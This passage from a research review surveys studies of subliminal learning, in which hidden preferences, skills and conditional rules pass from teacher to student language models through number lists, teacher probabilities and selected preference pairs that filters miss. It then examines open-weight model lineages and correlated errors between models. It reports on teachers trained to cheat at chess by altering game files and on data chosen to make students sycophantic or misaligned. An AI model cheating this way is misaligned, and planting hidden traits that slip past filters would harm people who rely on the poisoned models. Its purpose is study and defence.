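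This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OLMo's vectors didn't help on Qwen's unfiltered text either, where the trait was obvious. A vector can therefore fail this test for reasons unrelated to hidden signals in numbers. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that steering vectors need a fitted map to work in another model, since a student trained only on number lists has no such map.

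#### Students of prompted teachers

Hadley and Gultepe dispute that prompted teachers pass on a vector. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1-8B students on numbers from teachers given a cat prompt and teachers steered with a cat vector. Both kinds of student came to prefer cats. In students of steered teachers, activations shifted along the cat vector, most strongly at the layer where the teacher was steered. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak.

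Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to talk about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself causes. But Hadley and Gultepe also ran a test that doesn't depend on this choice, in which they froze the model and trained a single vector directly on the numbers. This vector worked better than a LoRA adapter on numbers from steered teachers but failed on numbers from prompted ones. The two studies used different models, so a vector may approximate a system prompt well in some models and badly in others. Blank and colleagues don't claim that a vector explains the whole effect, since in Qwen the student's vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats.

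### Which numbers carry the preference

Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation, that certain tokens are entangled. A model has many more tokens than its activations have entries, so the tokens' output vectors overlap, and raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated number such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the preference still passes when the training data contains no entangled tokens.

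Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of the preference to divergence tokens, which *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes as positions where teachers with different traits would continue differently. Suppose that at one position in a list, a teacher without a prompt gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.31 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.30. The cat prompt only has to shift these probabilities slightly to make 7 more likely than 6. At most other positions, one token is much more likely than the rest, and the prompt doesn't change which token that is. When Schrodi and colleagues left the divergence tokens out of the loss, the students did not acquire the preference.

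This may also explain an experiment in which Li and colleagues varied the inputs to the cat-loving teacher. The students preferred cats in 90.8% of answers after training on the teacher's continuations of random numbers, 63.1% after training on its responses to gibberish, and 34.3% after training on its responses to medical questions. Li and colleagues suggest that varied inputs reach more of the network. But a medical question also leaves the teacher fewer choices between almost equally likely tokens, where its prompt could change which one it picks.

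The order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, which sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists and drew new lists at random from these frequencies. The random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in versions of Pythia-160M, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters.

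The link between an animal and its numbers could be meaningful or accidental. A meaningful link might be that a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the base model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the link is at least partly an accident of the particular weights, as one would expect from the shared-initialization argument. However, this was only one kind of test, and noise might strengthen transfer in other ways.

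A hidden trait with no meaning can also transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to students in seven of eight models, though the shift was at most about 10 percentage points.

### Skills and conditional behaviours

A short prompt can give a model a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether teachers can pass on more complicated traits to students from the same base. Their teachers had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, to count letters, to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, or to cheat at chess by altering the game's files. The table shows the results for several Qwen models. The score for the random network is $R^2$, and the other scores are the percentages of correct letter counts, of French answers to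 prompts with a woman's name, and of games in which the model tried to cheat.

| Trait | Student's training text | Base model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network | Word lists and general answers | Almost no usable answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters | General answers | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| French after a woman's name | Number lists | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
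| Cheating at chess | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The random network gives the strongest evidence, because no model could have learned its outputs in pretraining. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn them. The student scored higher than the best linear prediction, which scored 0.27, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour from text that contained no digits. The French-speaking students learned the condition as well as the behaviour, and never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

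These traits could be dangerous in practice, but they transferred only under favourable conditions. For every trait except letter counting, the main result comes from students trained to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which provides more information than ordinary text. A student trained only on the teacher's words learned the answer format for the random network but none of its outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0. The French rule passed through plain number lists, but only after the researchers increased the number of lists from 90,000 to 4.5 million.

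#### Comparison with a single vector

If subliminal learning transmitted only a single steering vector, a good vector should perform as well as the student. For each of the two skills, Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on labelled examples and added it at the layer where it worked best.

| Test | Best single vector | Subliminal student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, inputs like those in training | 0.39 | 0.38 |
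| Random network, inputs halfway between whole numbers | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Counting 0 to 10 letters | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Counting 11 to 15 letters | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector had the advantage of labelled examples and still generalized worse than the students did, so the students had learned something that a single vector at one layer cannot fully express. Vectors at several layers might do better. Dubiński and colleagues did not make this comparison for the French rule or for chess, and their chess teacher was itself a steered model.

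These results limit the steering-vector account without contradicting its evidence, which comes mostly from prompted preferences. The shared-initialization argument holds for any small weight update, so it allows a teacher to pass on a skill as well as a preference. The common base also mattered for skills. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, it counted 9.5% of letters correctly, compared with 9.8% before, but direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

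### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these students were trained with LoRA adapters instead of by updating all their weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on this choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with adapters of different ranks on 10,000 number lists. The table shows how often the students' answers contained the target animal.

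| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 29.3% |

In most cases, transfer rose and then fell as rank increased, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. They found that transfer succeeded with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, but failed with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They traced the failure to a few adapter weights with very large gradients, which dominated the SGD updates.

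#### Learning rate and amount of data

In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) attributes the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need larger rates with their adapter scaling. After tuning the rate for each rank, Feng found that low ranks transferred the preference well from 10,000 lists, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 lists, every adapter rank transferred the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same level of transfer as the number of lists grew to a million.

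The extra lists have to be new. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists helped high ranks less than training twice on 25,800. Divergence tokens could explain this, because each new list can contain new positions where the trait changes which token the model picks, and many such positions together rule out other explanations for the numbers. But divergence tokens don't explain why high ranks need more of them. The success of low ranks fits the steering-vector account, since a low-rank adapter can easily add a single direction.

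Other experiments show that subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer. Nief and colleagues themselves got transfer with SGD. Morgulis and Hewitt, who steered their teachers instead of prompting them, got it with SGD and, separately, with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues combined the two, training all the weights of Pythia-160M with plain SGD, and the preference still transferred. Pythia-160M is a very small model, and SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, but one clear case is enough to rule out both requirements.

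Differences in training may also explain conflicting results for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1-8B, while students trained on lists from Hadley and Gultepe's prompted Llama teachers named the target animal nearly every time. Hadley and Gultepe used smaller batches and three times as many lists, so their students trained for about eleven times as many steps.

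#### Dependence on the system prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer dep 
ends on the system prompt, a result that doesn't depend on tuning the rank. Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker, preceded every list in the students' training. A rank-8 student mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 2.6% with no system prompt, and 1.0% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Changing the prompt in both training and testing had erratic effects. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, the wolf preference reached 97.9%, while the cat preference stayed at 0.6%.

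The adapter seems to store the preference at words that occur in every training example. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the preference remained, and when they switched it off only there, most of the preference disappeared. The effect is therefore fragile in the laboratory, but this fragility offers little protection in practice because developers often train and run a model with the same default prompt. Even with an empty system prompt, some preferences passed through the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

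An experiment can also fail to detect a preference the student already has. In one of Feng's runs with full fine-tuning, the probability of the word "cat" rose steadily from the start, but for a thousand training steps the student almost never named the cat, because its sampling software ignored all but the most likely tokens and "cat" was not yet among them.

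## Testing number-list transfer between models with different starting weights

The shared-initialization argument guarantees a push towards the teacher's trait only if both models start fine-tuning from the same weights. It doesn't rule out transfer between other models. An early test found no transfer between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, but the two differ in almost everything, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published experiments that separately vary the initial weights, the order of the training data, the text collection, the size and the architecture.

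### Changing one difference at a time

Most of the models tested are versions of Pythia-160M. EleutherAI trained these versions on the same text collection, the Pile, but varied the random seeds that set the initial weights and the order of the data. Two versions can therefore have the same initial weights, the same data order, both or neither.

EleutherAI had released three models that were supposed to keep the original data order but start from new weights. Tang and colleagues compared saved copies and found that after the first training step, these models had the original Pythia-160M's weights again. They therefore trained new models that did start from different weights.

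Pythia models only continue text, so a system prompt about loving dogs would not work as it does in a chat model. The researchers instead fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers trained each student on 10,000 of the teacher's lists. They measured the student's preference as the average probability it gave the animal as the next word after 50 other openings. This measure picks up small shifts that sampled answers could miss. Before any fine-tuning, the 160M models gave the animals in these tests a probability of about 0.1% to 1.2%.

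#### Students that beat every control

Each student has a control trained with the same settings, but on lists from the teacher's base model, before the teacher learned to prefer the animal. The student's gain is the probability it assigns to the animal minus the probability the control assigns.

Nobody knew in advance which training settings would work, so Tang and colleagues combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 student settings for most pairs of models. They counted "exceedances" rather than averaging over all the combinations, because an average could hide the transfer if only a few combinations transmit the preference. An exceedance is a student that gives the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models, including controls trained with other settings.

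Some students would pass this test by luck. If 300 students and 30 controls all came from the same distribution, about ten of the students would beat the highest control. To estimate how many would pass by luck, the researchers shuffled the student and control labels 20,000 times and recounted each time. For Pythia models with different initial weights and different data orders, 5,010 of 26,879 students passed with the true labels. The count was 586 or lower in 95% of the shuffles.

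The table shows the results, with gains in percentage points. The last two columns cover only the students that beat every control, so they describe successful transfers rather than the typical student.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
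| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo-1B, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initial weights, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initial weights, same text collection | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different initial weights and text collection | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
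| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row has far more exceedances than chance would produce, so the preference can transfer between models that don't have the same starting weights. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M can't have the same starting weights because their weight matrices have different shapes, yet the preference passed between them in both directions. It also passed in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

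In Pythia, however, a shared start greatly strengthens the effect. Averaged over all students, successful or not, those with the same model as their teacher gained 38 points more on dogs than those that shared only the initial weights. These in turn gained about 7 points more than students that shared neither the initial weights nor the data order. Sharing only the data order brought no detectable advantage in the average gain. These averages are more reliable than the medians, which leave out the failures and mix four animals. Even for dogs alone, the median is 5.6 points when both the initial weights and the data order differ and 3.3 when only the initial weights differ, although the share of students that succeeded was twice as high in the second case.

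#### The same start and the same model

The large gap between the first two rows makes sense because the theorem is about the weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two Pythia models that begin pretraining with the same random weights end it with different weights. Frankle and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, where two copies of one untrained network ended up with weights too different to average.

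Very small differences in pretraining can remove most of the advantage. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the same initial weights, data order and training software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order of adding up gradients, and the rounding errors grow over 143,000 steps. Transfer between the original and this near-copy was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

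The OLMo models have a billion parameters each and were trained on three text collections, and the animal was the elephant. Students again did best with a teacher made from their own base model, by 8 to 9 points on average. But when the text collections differed, sharing the initial weights gave no clear advantage. Perhaps training on different text moves a model further from its starting point than training on the same text in a new order. The experiment used only three collections and one animal, so the difference from Pythia may also have another cause.

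#### How far to trust the small gains

These gains are small, but they don't appear to come from number training simply disturbing the model and making it mention animals more. In controls for two cases where the gain between different Pythia models was large enough to examine, the probability of "dog" rose by about 3 and 4 points, while no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1. Preferences for trees and colours also passed between different models, though not every preference did so in every setting.

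The students' long training is a stronger reason for caution. Average gains between different Pythia models were still rising after 20 passes over the same lists. By then the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text, and their controls had declined similarly without acquiring the preference. Transfer was detectable much earlier, but the largest gains came from a training schedule that a developer would probably avoid. The OLMo students' text prediction hardly worsened.

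It is unclear how the preference transfers from one model to another. The theorem does not guarantee transfer here or rule it out, and the steering-vector account of Blank and colleagues mainly explains why transfer between models should be weak. Models trained on similar text might share a few associations between numbers and animals, but these experiments do not test whether they do.

### Passing the preference through probabilities

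In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced the number lists with on-policy distillation. The student read the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document from the Pile and wrote up to 128 more. The teacher then scored the continuation using its probabilities for the full vocabulary.

The teachers had learned their preference from about 8,000 invented documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. The controls trained with a placebo teacher, whose documents mentioned no animals. At every step, a filter discarded any continuation that mentioned an animal or a related word such as "cub" or "grizzly". It removed about a quarter of the students' text and about 4% of the controls' text. A language model then checked the remaining text and found possible references to the animal in 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'.

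Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, but students with a teacher made from their own base model no longer gained more than the others. A wider test of a preference for bears used Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a one-billion-parameter OLMo model from AMD and two small Qwen models. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with an average gain of at least 2 points. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more than it did from a teacher made from its own base model.

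The method also needs little text. In one set of tests, reusing a few hundred different passages produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 passages did.

#### Whether the data is still unrelated to bears

Suppose the student writes "In the woods they found a cabin". The sentence has nothing to do with bears, so it passes the filter. But when predicting the last word, the teacher may give "bear" a probability of 10% where the student gives it 1%, and training will raise the student's probability. The teacher's preference for bears is therefore visible in its probabilities, even though a reader couldn't detect it in the text.

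To see how much this matters, Tang and colleagues used a version of the loss that includes only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Words related to bears appeared in the bear-loving teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in its base model's. They then removed 43 tokens that name bears or nine other animals from the calculation. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the controls when Pythia-160M taught a copy of itself, and it almost disappeared when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M.

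Most of this transfer is therefore closer to Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, where a student learned a digit it had never seen from the teacher's small probabilities for "3". It isn't subliminal in the way it is with the number lists, where the student never sees the teacher's probability for an animal. It makes sense that the base model stops mattering, since any student can learn to give "bear" a higher probability.

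The effect that remains without the animal names could come from a hidden signal that depends on a shared base model. It could also come from related words, because the researchers removed only the names of the animals. For developers, this means that removing unwanted content from the text doesn't remove it from the probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues filtered the probabilities more carefully in their soft-label experiments on number lists. In their tests with the French rule and with cheating at chess, they kept only the probabilities of 29 tokens that can occur in such lists.

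#### The tokenizer requirement

Because the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, these tests need models with compatible tokenizers. Pythia and AMD's OLMo model share the first 50,277 entries of their vocabularies, and the two Qwen models share the first 151,665. Tang and colleagues ignored all other entries and prevented the student from writing them. The experiments did not include a pair such as a Llama student and a Qwen teacher, which would need one of the methods for mismatched vocabularies.

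The number-list results also don't show whether transfer works between models with very different tokenizers. Students that train on text can use any tokenizer, but Pythia and OLMo, despite their different architectures, have similar tokenizers that split numbers in similar ways.

### Senders and receivers

Swapping the teacher and student can greatly change the result. With number lists, three Pythia models, each with its own initial weights and data order, passed the dog preference more strongly to the original Pythia-160M than to each other. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the C4 text collection was a strong teacher for both others, and the one trained on the Dolma collection learned readily from both others.

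These roles can vary for the same model. The differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs. With soft labels, Pythia-160M taught every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as it taught itself, but learned little from any of them. The bear preference failed to pass in four pairs, each with Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher with at least a billion parameters.

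To study the teacher and student roles separately, Tang and colleagues used 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, which are copies that EleutherAI saved during pretraining. The checkpoints ran from step 75,000 to the end of pretraining at step 143,000. Each was used as a base for both teachers and students, giving 169 combinations. When both checkpoints were early, transfer was weak, even though the early teachers had learned their own preference almost perfectly. Transfer was strong only when both the teacher and the student started from later checkpoints.

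A simple formula describes most of the grid. If $a_t$ measures how well checkpoint $t$ teaches and $b_s$ how well checkpoint $s$ learns, the gain is approximately

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

Suppose checkpoint A has a teaching score of 0.9 and a learning score of 0.2, while B has 0.5 and 0.8, and the gain from a transfer is the teacher's teaching score times the student's learning score. B then gains 0.72 from A's lists, but A gains only 0.10 from B's. A student made from A gains only 0.18 from A's own lists, so testing A on itself would make it look like a poor teacher. The checkpoint at step 85,000 showed this pattern, as its lists produced a stronger preference in later checkpoints than in the 85,000-step model itself.

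Across 13 such grids, covering ten models and four animals, this product explained 85–97% of the variation. Adding a term for checkpoints that are close together in training raised this to 95–98%. The extended formula also fit three of four OLMo training runs well.

The soft-label grids start earlier, at the beginning of pretraining. Models could pass on the bear preference after 2,000 steps, but they could acquire it only after about 4,000. In all 33 grids, which included pairs of different models, a teacher from step 2,000 influenced students from late in pretraining, while late teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000.

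Each number-list grid compares checkpoints from a single training run, so the grids suggest but don't prove an explanation for the differences between separately trained models. They do show that the common test of training a copy of the teacher's base model on its lists is unreliable. Lists that have no effect on that copy may still affect another model that learns more readily.

### Larger models from different families

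Most of these students are tiny by current standards. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested two larger chat models from different companies. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt about loving cats and had it write a million number lists. They then trained a Qwen student and a Llama 3.1-8B student on the same lists, using several adapter settings, and asked each student for its favourite animal. The Qwen student answered "cat" 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the setting. The Llama student did so a few percent of the time, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

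Qwen and Llama differ in tokenizer as well as in architecture, training data and initial weights, so they are a harder test than Pythia and OLMo. But Feng and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they compared the Llama student with the untrained model rather than with a student of an unprompted Qwen teacher. A smaller experiment with 200,000 lists and two runs per student showed the same gap between Qwen and Llama. Schrodi and colleagues had also reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

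Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter-counting ability between model families when they trained a Nemotron student on a Qwen teacher's answers. After training on 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions, the student got 9.5% of the letter-counting questions right. A control student scored 9.3% after training on answers from a Qwen model that had not practised counting letters.

With 3,300 test questions, a gain of two points would probably have been visible, but a gain of half a point would not. The test also used far less data than the Llama experiment, concerned a skill rather than a preference, and used prose as the teacher's data. Both results fit the view that hidden signals pass much more weakly between families than within a model, but neither shows whether a skill would pass given a million examples.

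### Choosing preference data to carry a trait

In all the methods so far, a biased teacher produces something for the student to imitate. In logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher only chooses among existing texts. These come from a preference dataset, the kind of data developers use to teach chat models which answers people like. Each prompt $p$ in the dataset has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$.

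The method measures how much a system prompt $s$, for example one about loving owls, shifts the teacher towards the preferred response. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, with $\pi$ for the teacher's probability, the score of a pair is

$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

Suppose that without the owl prompt, the two responses have log-probabilities of −40 and −42, so the preferred one leads by 2. With the owl prompt, they have −41 and −46, so the lead grows to 5. The score is the increase in the lead, 3, even though the owl prompt made both responses less likely and neither needs to mention an owl. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student on them with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A single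 pair contains almost no information about owls, but training on thousands of pairs with the same slight bias can shift the student toward owls.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected parts of Tulu 2.5, an existing collection of preference data, that make students sycophantic or misaligned. They report that the selected data also has these effects on students other than the model used to select it.

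One likely reason is that the selected pairs carry meaning that other models can also use. A prompt that asks for flattery should favour agreeable answers, and those answers are agreeable whichever model processes them. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence for this with SALVE, a method for finding a system prompt that would explain a dataset. SALVE fits a soft prompt to the data, has the model put it into words, and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. It produced descriptions of the hidden trait even when one model had selected the pairs and another did the search.

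SALVE also worked on number lists when Qwen searched for the prompt behind lists it had written itself, naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The lists therefore contain information about the animal that Qwen can recover by searching, even though models cannot identify the animal just by reading them. Selected preference pairs seem to depend less on one model's weights than number lists do. Feng and colleagues recount that prose has also transferred preferences between model families after researchers filtered out references to those preferences.

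## Whether separate lineages limit the spread of harmful traits among open-weight models

Traits transfer better within a lineage than between unrelated models, whether through adapters, averaged weights or number lists that carry hidden preferences. A harmful trait in one lineage might therefore tend to stay there. How much this protects people depends on how many lineages they use and whether harmful traits can spread by other routes.

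### The largest families on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to *Spanner* (2026), the site had 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled "text generation". Many are derivatives of a few companies' base models. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions, adapters, merges and quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

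Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. In a summer 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and growing by about 200 a day. Alibaba's own figure, reported by Fortune (2026), was over 300,000, so the total evidently depends on what one counts.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked each model family's share of new derivatives, excluding copies repackaged for personal computers and anything with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the same concentration. More companies released open models in 2025, but developers increasingly fine-tuned those from only five organizations.

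The models people fine-tune most are not always the ones they use most. Lambert and Brand also report figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the tokens and Xiaomi's 27.2%. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month.

Qwen's 69% is the combined share of many lineages. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune, in several generations and many sizes. Any two that it pretrained separately belong to different lineages despite the shared name.

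### Recorded and unrecorded ancestry

These counts rely mainly on the "base_model" tag, which names a model's parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) draws family trees from such links. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized copies, so a large family may contain many near-duplicates.

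If the tag is missing, researchers have to look elsewhere. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators searched each model's description, code repository and paper for a parent. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) groups models with incomplete ancestry with true base models. An unrecorded descendant can therefore look like the start of a new lineage, which makes the population seem more diverse than it is. Tests on the weights can identify some unrecorded descendants, as Zhu and colleagues showed with Llemma, and *Spanner* proposes a measure that also works across architectures and tokenizers. But neither tags nor tests show whose text a model learned from, so a model that started from random weights and then trained on millions of Claude's answers has no recorded parent.

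### The case for separate lineages

An adapter that makes one model give dangerous medical advice is unlikely to work on a base model from another lineage. Merging with the faulty model, or training on number lists it generated, is also much less likely to pass the fault to a model from another lineage than to one from the same lineage.

A mismatch between two models' weights blocks faulty adapters even when nobody has noticed the fault, whereas a filter can remove only what its designers thought to look for.

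The obvious objection is that the boundary protects few models if most of them share a base. The probability that two randomly chosen models share one is

$$\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of models built on base $i$. Take an invented population with five bases and shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10%. Both models come from the largest base with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and adding the other squares gives 0.265. A boundary then separates about 73% of pairs. The table compares this with two other invented populations.

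| Shares of the bases | Probability that two models share a base |
|---|---|
| 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% | 0.265 |
| One with 70%, four with 7.5% each | 0.513 |
| Ten with 7% each, four with 7.5% each | 0.072 |

When one base model has a 70% share, the boundary separates fewer than half of all pairs. In the last row, the 70% belongs to a brand with ten separate, equally popular base models. Lambert and Brand's figures for Qwen and Meta alone would give a 0.49 probability that two models share a lineage if each brand were a single lineage, but the true probability could be far lower because a brand can include several lineages.

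### Faults in a common ancestor

The descendants of a base model all start with its faults, so those faults don't need to pass between them. In the invented populations, a fault in the base with the most descendants would reach 40% of all models in one case and 70% in the other. If each of the five bases were equally likely to have the fault, the average reach would be 20% in both cases, because the five shares add up to 100%. Concentration makes the worst case worse without changing this average, and it gives an attacker an obvious target.

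The fault can also enter through a model derived from the original. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* found that, in a set of 143 models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction-tuned version had the most links to other models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. An error in a popular copy could reach everyone who builds on it, even if the original is sound.

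Descendant models don't necessarily keep every trait they inherit. *Spanner* cites a study titled *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* If ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a base model's safety training, it might also weaken a harmful trait, but nobody can count on that. A descendant may also lose a safeguard but keep the fault the safeguard was meant to contain.

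### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

Separate lineages can't prevent faults that each develops on its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice tests to look for such faults. It considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on many correct answers anyway.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
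|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Related models agreed more often than average. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other's language model, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points. The data do not isolate the effect of a shared base, because two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights.

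More accurate models from different companies also tend to make more similar mistakes. On Helm, the fitted formula predicts 13.5 points more agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy than between two average models.

#### Tempting answers and shared data

These errors can arise without inherited weights. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and any model that doesn't know the right one picks them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two such models agree with probability

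$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

even if neither has any connection with the other. Random guessing would give 0.33. The models only have to find the same answer tempting, which is likely if they learned from much the same web pages, with the same popular misconceptions. This could also explain why accurate models err alike. They have already learned the easy questions, so a larger part of their remaining mistakes may come from questions with a misleading option. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations, such as those that let vec2vec translate embeddings, may contribute too.

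*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Shared errors explain only part of the majority vote's lower score, since weak models can also outvote a strong one.

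#### Counting independent opinions

The value of asking several models depends on how far their errors correlate. If $n$ models have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters the paper gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models if their questions were harder to predict, because an event that nobody could have foreseen surprises every forecaster at once.

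*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of model judges titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula above, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if their errors correlate at about 0.44.

#### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, the graded model gets 60, and both are right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 5 of these, the graded model scores 55 + 5 = 60, which matches its true score. If they agree on 9, it scores 64, and if they agree on all 15, it scores 70.

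In the experiments, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as a mistake. Kim and colleagues also summarize work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who likewise found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

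#### Monoculture in hiring

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, which is called algorithmic monoculture, a person rejected by that model may be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms used one model with identical rankings, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If the firms ranked people at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none.

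Having a choice of models helped a great deal but still left many people with no chance at any firm. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the models were correct to agree in rejecting them. In a theoretical paper that Kim and colleagues cite, Peng and Garg (2024) argue that monoculture can also leave applicants better off on average, because those who receive offers have more firms to choose from.

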